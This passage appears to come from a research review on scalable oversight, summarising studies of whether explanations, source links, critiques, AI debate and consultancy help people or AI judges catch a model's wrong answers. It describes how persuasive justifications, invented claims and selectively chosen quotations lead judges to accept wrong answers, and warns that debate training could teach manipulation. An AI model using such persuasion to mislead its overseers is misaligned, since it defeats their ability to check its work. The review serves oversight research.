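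Another group saw two explanations from ChatGPT, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. They relied on wrong explanations less, but were no more accurate than people who read the paragraphs. Si and colleagues compare this to a single-turn debate, but neither side could answer the other, which is the part of debate that matters most to the optimists. In the Neptune example, ChatGPT argued against the claim by noting that the planet has 14 known moons and concluding that it didn't have more than 13. An opponent would have pointed out the error, but here the reader had to spot it. Showing people the paragraphs together with a single explanation also reduced over-reliance, but didn't make them more accurate than the paragraphs alone did.

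A larger experiment with a newer model supported similar conclusions about explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, links to three web pages, both, or neither. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Theta was therefore similar to a consultant that argues for an assigned answer, except that participants could not question it.

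| Theta's response | Accepted when right (*h*) | Accepted when wrong (*f*) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

Discrimination is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Comparing the rows with each other is more useful than taking any single figure as typical.

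When answers had no links, an explanation raised people's reliance on right answers (*h*) by 11 points and on wrong answers (*f*) by about 5, so discrimination improved by about 6 points. When answers had links, an explanation raised *h* by 6.5 points and *f* by 8.7, so discrimination got slightly worse. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people rely more on both right and wrong answers, which is a fair reading of these mixed results.

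Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Responses with an explanation but no links averaged 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong, so an overseer could not have used these ratings to tell which answers were right. Explanations also made participants more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong.

Length can have a similar effect. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people were more confident in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more likely to be right. People also judged a model's answers more accurately when its explanations expressed as much uncertainty as the model had. This suggests that the wording of an explanation can inform people as well as mislead them, provided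 the model tends to be less certain when it is wrong.

In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of this gap. The 69.7% acceptance rate is more worrying than the gap, because people could have caught the Brazil mistake by doing simple arithmetic on numbers in the explanation, without knowing more than the model.

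### A score for the explanation

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, proposed a way to measure whether a model's explanations help people catch its errors. They call this property *error verifiability*. A rater (a person or another AI) sees a question and a model's answer, and says whether the answer is correct. A rater then judges the same answer with the model's written justification. Zhu and colleagues divide the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was correct and whether the first verdict, without the justification, was right:

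| | First verdict right | First verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer correct | TP | FN |
| Model's answer incorrect | TN | FP |

The labels are the usual ones for a test. FP, for example, stands for false positive, an incorrect answer that the rater accepted at first. Within each cell, *v* is the share of verdicts that are right once the rater has read the justification. The score, *v*<sub>bal</sub>, is the average of the four:

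*v*<sub>bal</sub> = ¼ (*v*<sub>TP</sub> + *v*<sub>FN</sub> + *v*<sub>TN</sub> + *v*<sub>FP</sub>)

A judge who accepts everything gets the top row right and the bottom row wrong, and scores 0.5 however accurate the model is. A judge who ignores the justification and repeats the first verdict also scores 0.5, because the left column is then right and the right column wrong. So the score goes up only if the justification helps judges change wrong verdicts without spoiling right ones. The score equals ½ + ½(*h* − *f*), except that the cases a judge would have got wrong alone count for half of *h* and half of *f*, however rare they are. This makes *v*<sub>bal</sub> a good measure of what a justification adds, but it doesn't predict how accurate a judge would be on an ordinary mix of cases.

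Zhu and colleagues scored seven models on mathematics problems and factual questions. For the most part, the more accurate models had lower scores. Here are four of them on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Model | Accuracy | *v*<sub>bal</sub> | Errors caught that raters first missed (*v*<sub>FP</sub>) | Errors caught that raters first caught (*v*<sub>TN</sub>) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
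| OLMo2-7B | 75.4% | 0.760 | 47% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.9% | 0.804 | 60% | 76% |
| Grok-4 | 92.7% | 0.627 | 7% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.9% | 0.569 | 7% | 26% |

The last column shows the most striking result. When raters saw only DeepSeek-V3's answers, they recognized that some were wrong, but after reading its justifications they rejected only about a quarter of those. One exception to the pattern is Llama 4 Maverick on MATH500, a set of competition problems, where it was right 90% of the time and had the highest *v*<sub>bal</sub> of all seven models, at 0.833.

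Every number in that table comes from the three small commercial models that Zhu and colleagues used as raters, so the finding that better models are no easier to check hasn't been established for people. Even for AI raters, the finding calls for caution, because a model that is right 98% of the time makes only about four mistakes in 200 questions, and those four would determine half of its *v*<sub>bal</sub>. A strong model also tends to fail on harder questions than a weak one does, so the raters may have missed its errors because the questions were harder, not because its prose was more convincing. Zhu and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing identical justifications across models.

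The raters could reason for up to 256 tokens (a couple of hundred words) when they had only the answer, but had to reply immediately when they also had the justification. The researchers chose this setup because it best matched the verdicts of human participants, though it did so only slightly better than letting raters reason in both conditions. On the items used for this comparison, reasoning raised the raters' accuracy with justifications from 85% to 91%. A more careful reader might therefore have caught some of the errors that raters missed after reading DeepSeek-V3's justifications.

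Nineteen university students each judged eight mathematics answers with justifications and eight without, all from MATH500, with four minutes per answer. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. That difference is about four verdicts and could easily be chance. The justifications didn't noticeably help these students, but the result isn't good evidence that they did harm.

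The students weren't weaker judges, either. They had passed a screening test on similar problems, and they could usually tell whether an answer was right without seeing how the model had reached it. The AI raters were more like weaker judges when they had to reply at once without a justification. On the same problems, their accuracy rose from 55% without justifications to 85% with them. Part of that rise came from the study's design, because the researchers had picked half of the problems from those on which an instant verdict was wrong. Still, justifications may help people who can't solve a problem more than they help people who can.

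Zhu and colleagues also tried to make justifications easier to check. They had a model rewrite them in numbered steps, in more precise language or in fewer words. None of these worked consistently, and on GSM8K they all lowered *v*<sub>bal</sub>. Two other methods did better. For mathematics, a model compared the justification with several alternative solutions and rewrote it to point out where they disagreed. This raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by between 0.02 and 0.08 for all three models tested, but it didn't work reliably on factual questions. For those, the researchers had a stronger model check every claim in the justification and add a note to any it found wrong or couldn't verify, which raised *v*<sub>bal</sub> by between 0.03 and 0.09.

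Both successful methods add information that the original justification lacked. The factual method requires a fact-checker that knows more than the model being checked, and an overseer may not have one if that model is the most capable available. Making the model sound less certain when its confidence was low barely helped, because its confidence poorly predicted when it was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues reported a more hopeful result, but they tested people, while Zhu and colleagues tested AI raters.

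### Making it cheap to check

In most of these studies, people could have checked more than they did. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) argues that not checking is often sensible. If checking an explanation takes nearly as much effort as doing the task, people will either do the task themselves or trust the AI. In five experiments, a total of 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Their over-reliance on it depended on how difficult the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. Explanations could reduce over-reliance when they saved people enough of the work of checking.

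This may explain why so many earlier studies found no benefit from explanations. It also fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify an answer, but adds the condition that people must find checking worth the effort. An overseer could therefore improve people's judgement by making checks quicker or paying more for correct verdicts, without changing what the model says. The evidence comes from mazes, where anyone can see whether a route crosses a wall, and higher pay won't help a judge who can't understand the proof.

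The failure of Zhu and colleagues' simpler justifications may not count against this account. A justification that is easier to read isn't necessarily easier to check, and the shorter versions may have left out details that would have exposed an error. In addition, the raters were AI models, which read whatever they were given and don't get tired or bored. If explanations help people mainly by saving them effort, the experiment could have missed the effect.

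Links to web pages were the most useful addition in Kim and colleagues' experiment. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised *h* by 6 points and lowered *f* by 10, so discrimination improved by 16 points. People weren't simply agreeing more, because they accepted Theta's wrong answers less often, though they still accepted 68% of them.

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people did open one, they accepted 82% of Theta's correct answers and 63% of its incorrect ones, a difference of 19 points. When they had links but didn't open them, they accepted 75% of correct answers and 76% of incorrect ones, and so couldn't tell the two apart. People chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the links. The linked pages were also real and mostly accurate, whereas a model that chose its own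 sources could pick misleading ones. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

Adding an explanation partly undid the benefit of the links. When Theta gave an explanation with the links, people accepted 77% of its wrong answers instead of 68%, and they opened the links slightly less often. Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people look at them first. People may also check more when someone is watching. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 participants used ChatGPT while thinking aloud to a researcher, and they opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment.

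In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence even easier to reach. Their 208 participants each considered eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict and a percentage for how certain it was, based on two documents. Participants could open both documents on the same screen with a click. Some participants also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of what made the AI more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. The researchers left out the names of the sources so that participants had to judge the documents by their contents.

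Participants in Warren and colleagues' study said the documents were their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong, certain or uncertain, and with or without an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when it seemed incomplete or mistaken. They also found explanations helpful, particularly when the AI was right or very certain. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, responses with explanations were rated higher for right answers than for wrong ones only when they also had links (5.99 against 5.44). Access to evidence may help people see which explanations are good, although Warren and colleagues had no group without documents for comparison.

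Bansal and colleagues' experiment showed that what people find useful isn't the same as what improves their verdicts. In trial sessions before their study, Warren and colleagues first asked people whether each claim was true, without a time limit, and participants tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. To get people to use it, the researchers set a five-minute limit and asked them instead to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research. People with all the evidence and plenty of time may not need a model's explanation, but an overseer with hundreds of flags to review is more likely to rely on it.

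Letting judges choose to do more research would also help in disputes over labels. A judge who can't tell whether a flag is right could pass the case to someone with more time or expertise instead of guessing. An experiment that forces people to accept or reject each claim can't test whether they know which cases to pass on.

Besides explanations that support an answer, a model can write *critiques*, which point out what is wrong with it. Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would have missed, including some that human writers had deliberately inserted. McAleese and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise computer code. These models found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but also reported bugs that didn't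 exist. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

A critique gives the judge a reason to reject a claim, so it tends to lower *f* when the flaw is real and *h* when it isn't. Suppose a critic helps the judge from the start of this section, who accepts 85% of correct claims and 45% of incorrect ones after reading the explanations. The critic finds a real flaw in 40% of the incorrect claims that the judge would have accepted, and invents one in 5% of the correct ones. If the judge believes every critique, *f* falls from 45% to 27% and *h* from 85% to about 81%, so discrimination rises from 40 points to about 54. If the critic also objected to 40% of the correct claims, *h* would fall to 51% and discrimination to 24 points, which is worse than having no critic.

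The judge in this example never has to understand a critique, so all the improvement comes from the critic's ability to tell good claims from bad. To do better than the critic, the judge would have to recognise some of the critic's false alarms. The model that made the original claim may be best able to explain why an objection is mistaken.

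## Debates about a text the judge has not read

Debate lets each side answer the other's objections, which a single explanation or critique doesn't allow. Much of the evidence on how people judge debates comes from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about long stories. Two studies from 2022 found that debate didn't help people answer these questions, while two from 2023 and 2024 found that it helped a lot. The later studies changed several things at once, so it isn't obvious which change mattered.

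### Adding arguments to quotations

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each question had one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Each argument was limited to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was larger if that answer was wrong. Neither side could reply to the other.

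The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds per question. They could open the story, but it was about 5,000 words long, so they could only skim or search it. Some judges had nothing else, some also had the quotations, and some had both the quotations and the arguments. Parrish and colleagues break down the accuracy figures by how they had chosen the wrong answer. It was either one that had fooled people who skimmed the story, one that careful readers had named as the best decoy, or both:

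| What judges had | Fooled skimmers | Best decoy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Story and quotations | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding arguments then lowered it by 2 to 5 points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect.

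Lack of time probably doesn't explain this. In a pilot, time limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, and the typical judge in the main study answered in about a minute. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey, 21 said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them, and they were no more or less accurate than the others. Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer. Since right and wrong arguments were about equally long, this would raise both *h* and *f*.

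The arguments might have failed because nobody challenged them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 who did best. These judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals, with up to five minutes for each and access to the story throughout. They could also abstain. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and later for those who were less than 75% sure. The final verdicts were:

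| Abstaining pays below | What judges had | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Story, quotations and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

If we leave out abstentions, judges with arguments were right 78% of the time under the first set of bonuses, and judges without them were right 81% of the time. That difference could easily be due to chance. Under the second set, both groups were right 83% of the time.

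The writing wasn't obviously to blame. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the average was above 7 out of 10 for both right and wrong answers. Most rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to rebut. But the researchers noticed that some questions suited debate better than others. A writer defending the wrong answer to a factual question had to lie or quote out of context. If the question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both answers could be partly right and the arguments were more evenly matched.

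### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges open the story at all, so the judges had to depend on the debaters. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotations, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant had twice as much space, so that judges saw as much text per round as in a debate.

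The judge could question the debaters between rounds and chose when to stop. After each round, the judge stated a probability for each answer, and at the end received a score:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who immediately assigns 50% to each answer scores −1. One who stops at 95% confidence in an answer scores about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong, so the scoring heavily penalizes confident errors. A small penalty for continuing discouraged judges from prolonging the debate until they had seen most of the story.

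Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimate that the best possible score was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had faulty answers. They report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds (an average of 2.7 in debates and 4.0 in consultancies). Debaters wrote more per round, so by the same averages judges had only about a tenth less text to read in debates than in consultancies.

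Human consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, so *f* was 40%. If consultants were assigned right and wrong answers about equally often, *h* must have been about 88% to give an overall accuracy of 74%. In debates, *h* was 84% and *f* was 16%. Adding an opponent therefore made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers but slightly worse at accepting right ones, and raised discrimination from about 48 points to 68.

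The evidence for the ten-point gap is limited. With 154 debates and 96 consultancies, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the formats were equally good. Many judgements also shared a story, a question or a judge, so they weren't fully independent. The team designed the consultancies partway through the study, when the group of participants had already changed. After the researchers allowed for differences between judges, the gap was only just statistically significant.

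They also ran the experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, and this time debate had no advantage:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges rated it worse than the human debaters at answering its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer 87% of the time when it argued as a consultant for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who catches a clumsy lie can tell that the consultant is arguing for the wrong answer, whereas an honest consultant can never completely remove the judge's doubt.

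### AI debaters

Khan and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of the model, and had it write 16 candidate arguments for each turn. A second copy, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each argument was to persuade a judge, and the one it rated highest went into the debate. They selected the consultants' arguments in the same way. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and each argument could be up to 150 words for a debater and 300 for a consultant.

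The data-labelling company Pareto recruited 30 judges, and the researchers kept 21 after a training phase and a test. They chose the judges who tended to agree with the others and explained their verdicts well, rather than those who had got the most answers right. An overseer with no answer key could select judges in the same way. But selecting for agreement could also favour people who make the same mistakes, which is a disadvantage if a model is looking for such mistakes.

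The judges practised for five weeks while the researchers adjusted the experiment. In the final test, they gave 953 verdicts on 47 new questions without learning whether they had been right. For comparison, Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4-Turbo as a judge. The accuracies were:

| | Human judges | GPT-4-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |

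The 60% figure for people comes from a different set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain from debate is approximate. Consultancy is a closer comparison because it used the same 47 questions. Debate also beat consultancy in the pilot experiments, where judges were right in 86% to 92% of debates despite changes to the prompts, models and word limits.

In about half of the final test, the human judges could question the debaters between rounds, and in the rest they only read a finished transcript. Their accuracy was the same either way. Khan and colleagues had expected judges to benefit from directing the debate toward whatever they were unsure about.

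### How much to trust a confident judge

An overseer could use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to someone with more time. In Khan and colleagues' transcript-only debates, judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so about 77% of the rest must have been correct. At every confidence cutoff, the verdicts that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

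These judges were also underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their stated confidence implied. GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident on the same transcripts. In Michael and colleagues' debates, human judges were also overconfident when they felt most certain, and were right only 88% of the time when they gave an answer a probability of at least 95%. Their average score was −0.89, barely better than if they had stated 50% on every question. A judge who was right 84% of the time and stated 84% after every debate would have scored about −0.7. The verdicts in these debates were therefore useful, but the judges' stated confidence was not a safe guide to which verdicts to check.

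Combining several judges helped more. Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that up to six judges had placed in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. This raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They don't know whether accuracy rose because the judges made different mistakes or because the AI debaters argued better in some debates than in others. If the second explanation is right, an overseer could get much of the benefit by running several debates on each question.

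### What quotations do

The quotation tool in Khan and colleagues' experiment verified a quotation only if it matched the text exactly, apart from capital letters and punctuation, so changing a single word left it unverified. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. The tool couldn't detect whether a genuine quotation was misleading, so the opposing debater had to point that out.

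Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the pilots, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. Poor choice of quotations was also the most common cause of wrong verdicts, contributing to 67% of them, often because the debater arguing for the right answer had missed a decisive passage. In 26% of the wrong verdicts, quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer.

Khan and colleagues tested how much the tool mattered by varying what the debaters could say, but only with an AI judge. The judge was least accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because the debater defending the wrong answer could make things up. It did better when they could do both, and best when they could only quote. In the first 2022 study, by Parrish and colleagues, human judges also did slightly better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

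This finding raises doubts about debate as Irving and colleagues described it, because it suggests that judges are helped mainly by the evidence and that the arguments around it may help the liar more than the honest debater. But two opposing debaters still chose the quotations in Khan and colleagues' test, and a single adviser who could only quote might leave out the decisive passage. Without a debate, the judge would also have to work out what each quotation proved, which may be easy for a short story but much harder for a computer program.

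Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give judges verified evidence. If a judge can't check quotations against the hidden story, a dishonest debater can invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right. They suggest that the evidence might come from simulators in mathematical debates and from experimental data in physics debates. A debater would still have to make that evidence understandable.

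### More persuasive debaters and consultants

An overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can't train debaters to make judges more accurate, but can reward them for winning. Khan and colleagues tested whether debaters that win more often also make judges more accurate. They built 20 debaters from several language models. Some wrote one argument per turn, and others selected the most persuasive of up to 32. A few revised their arguments after reading criticism from another copy of the model. The debaters competed in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

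The researchers rated each debater's persuasiveness on the Elo scale, which chess players use to compare their strength. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, then

chance that the first wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win 64% of the time. Each debater argued for both right and wrong answers, so it couldn't earn a high rating just by getting the easier side.

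Almost all debaters were more persuasive when they were defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. The researchers then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on a new set of questions. The judge chose the right answer more often when the debaters had a higher rating. But in consultancy, the judge became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

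Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because the models' earlier training had encouraged honesty. The models were already good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so selecting the most persuasive of 16 arguments could improve their arguments for wrong answers more. In a consultancy, *f* then rises faster than *h*, but in a debate the opponent also becomes better at exposing false claims.

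The AI results don't isolate the effect of persuasiveness, though. The best predictor of a debater's rating was which language model it used, and a more capable model also understands the story better and finds better quotations. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations. But choosing among more candidate arguments improved the judge's accuracy even when the underlying model stayed the same, so differences between models don't explain the whole effect.

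The evidence from human judges is weaker. Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, which had both rated lower than GPT-4-Turbo in the tournament. People were less accurate than they had been with GPT-4-Turbo, but their accuracy was almost the same for the two models, even though the models' ratings were 139 points apart. An AI judge's ratings are therefore only a rough guide to what persuades people. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy when skilled people argued in place of GPT-4. This is consistent with the AI results, but either difference could be due to chance.

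Training a model to win debates would also optimize it for persuasion much more strongly than choosing the best of 16 arguments does, and might teach it to manipulate judges through rhetoric. The models in these experiments often gave up when they had to defend a wrong answer, so the researchers rewrote the prompts to discourage this. They warn that the results might not hold for models that are willing and able to deceive.

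### Why the results changed

The experiments differed in several ways:

| | Debaters | Access to the story | Rounds | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Freelance writers | 90 seconds | 1 | Quotations without arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Freelance writers | Five minutes per verdict | 2 | Quotations without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | Mostly student debaters | None | 2.7 on average | Consultancy |
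| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 3 | Consultancy |

The results seem to contradict each other partly because the studies used different baselines. In the first 2022 study, people with quotations and arguments were between 1 and 5 points more accurate than people with only the story. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit because they compared quotations and arguments with quotations alone. Neither later study made that comparison with human judges. People might have done just as well in 2023 and 2024 if they had read only the debaters' quotations.

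*Access to the story* may also matter. Michael and colleagues suspect that Parrish's judges paid little attention to the arguments because they could learn as much by skimming the story. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving the same debates to some judges who could skim the story and others who could not.

The presence of quotations alone can't explain the change. Parrish's writers also used genuine quotations, which they selected by highlighting text in the story, and a judge could click on one to see it in context. Quotations may have become more valuable once judges had no other access to the story, but the studies don't test this.

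After their first study, Parrish and colleagues suggested adding more rounds, but in their second study they found no benefit from adding rebuttals. Michael and colleagues argue that debates with no limit on rounds are different, because a debater who might always face another round has more reason not to lie. But human judges in Khan and colleagues' study reached 88% accuracy with a fixed limit of three rounds. When Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds with AI judges, accuracy in debate didn't improve after the first or second round. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports that AI judges were equally accurate with one and two turns. People may make better use of long debates than AI judges do, so these results don't settle whether more rounds would help human judges.

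Michael and colleagues also thought letting judges question the debaters had helped. Khan and colleagues tested this directly with human judges and found no difference, at least for AI debaters.

The evidence for *debater skill* is better, since weaker AI debaters led to less accurate human verdicts. However, those debates used a different set of questions from the main test, and nobody has compared Parrish's writers with the student debaters. Skill in selecting arguments also does not fully explain the success with AI debaters. Khan and colleagues' first pilot used a version of GPT-4 like the one in Michael and colleagues' study and did not select for persuasive arguments. People were still right in at least 86% of the pilot's transcript-only debates, compared with 78% in Michael and colleagues' study. The two teams used different prompts, questions and judges, and any of these could explain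 the higher accuracy.

Finally, the later judges had more *training*. Michael and colleagues' participants saw the right answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. Khan and colleagues' judges had weeks of practice. Parrish's crowd workers also got feedback, and their accuracy rose by about four points with experience. The gain was about the same whether or not they saw arguments, so practice didn't teach them to use the arguments better. None of the studies compared trained and untrained judges of the same debates, so the effect of training is also conjecture.

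### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Michael and colleagues deliberately made the consultant wrong half the time, so it is much less reliable than an ordinary AI assistant. They describe consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. They acknowledge that a real model may be right more than half the time.

The difference could decide which method looks better. Take the judges of human consultants, with an *h* of about 88% and an *f* of 40%, and suppose they treated a more reliable adviser in exactly the same way. If the adviser were right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be

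0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.85

which is slightly above the 84% that judges reached in debates. The two methods would break even with an adviser who was right about 86% of the time. And with an adviser who was right 90% of the time, accepting every answer would beat both.

An even split is more realistic for disputes. In the earlier example of a model that was right in 90% of all cases but only 61% of disputes, the same judges would score about 77% with a single adviser. They would still score about seven points higher with debate, if it worked as well as it did for the stories.

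Deliberate dishonesty also makes consultancy harder for the judge than ordinary assistance in some respects. A consultant defending a wrong answer may hide the passage that disproves it, while an assistant that has made an honest mistake might quote that passage if the judge asked. But GPT-4's deliberate falsehoods were easy to catch, and an assistant that is sincerely mistaken might explain its answer more convincingly and show no signs of lying. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

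A more realistic version would let the model choose which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2024 post in which Fabien Roger proposed this and called it *open consultancy*. The judge would then face the model's real mistakes, as often as the model made them. But to find out how judges handled wrong answers, an experimenter would need enough questions that the model got wrong.

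Debate may also do better than consultancy only because the judge sees evidence for both answers, rather than because the debaters attack each other. *Double consultancy* tests this by showing the judge two consultants who argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, AI judges were more accurate with trained debaters than with trained double consultants, even in a single-turn version where neither side could reply and the two formats looked identical to the judge. Before training, the two formats had produced equal accuracy. So some of the benefit came from what the models learned by competing, and wouldn't appear if an overseer asked two models without this training for opposing arguments.

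Measuring judges' accuracy before they hear any arguments also helps show whether debate improves their decisions or just does less harm than consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which tested claims about COVID-19 and had no hidden text, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, consultancy seems to have helped, since judges scored 78% with it and 60% without help.

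### Less informed, but not less able

The main criticism of these experiments is that hiding a story from judges makes them less informed but no less able. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that "the difference between strong and weak is only in access to information." Their AI judge was the same model as the debaters. The human judges could have answered most of the questions by reading the stories, since people with unlimited time get at least 89% of the hard QuALITY questions right. Debate brought the judges close to what they could have done alone with an hour or so to read, which is useful but doesn't show that debate can help people judge questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

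Michael and colleagues call hiding the text from the judge a limited kind of expertise gap, and say it isn't clear whether the results would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning. They defend hidden stories as a way to imitate systems that know far more than their judges. The design also forces judges to use the debate. Khan and colleagues had tried AI debates without a hidden text and found little benefit. They note that a judge who can answer from their own knowledge may ignore the debaters.

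Some real disputes do resemble these experiments. If a model has read ten thousand pages of company records and the overseer has time to read two, the overseer lacks information but could understand any page the model quoted. Even then, the evidence might be harder to quote than a passage in a short story. The researchers also chose questions that every careful reader had answered correctly, so that each had a clear answer in the text, but an overseer can't choose disputes that way.

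The judges also had no answer of their own to defend. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Michael and colleagues say they did not test debate against strong existing views, which someone defending their own label might have. Khan and colleagues raise a further problem with facts that a model learned during training. The model may be right about such a fact but have no passage to quote, and the judge would then find the opponent's denial just as convincing.

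## Debates where the judge lacks knowledge or skill instead of a text

In most technical disputes, the debaters have an advantage because they know more or reason better than the judge. Few researchers have tested human judges in such disputes, and the results are weaker than the 84% and 88% accuracy that judges reached when only the debaters could read the story containing the answer.

### Little-known science

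Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics such as controlled nuclear fusion, planets outside the solar system and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules). They recruited about 690 people online and excluded those who failed an attention check or rushed, which left 507.

Each participant first chose between two broad statements about a topic, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. About half chose the false one. Participants then chose between two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They either read a debate or questioned a consultant, then answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

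One pair of narrower statements concerned American policy in the 1970s. The "true" statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The "false" one was that the government funded exploratory research and lost interest after concluding that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the first statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but one who doesn't has only the debaters' conflicting claims to go on.

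The main results were:

| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | rose from 58 to 68 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | rose from 57 to 73 |

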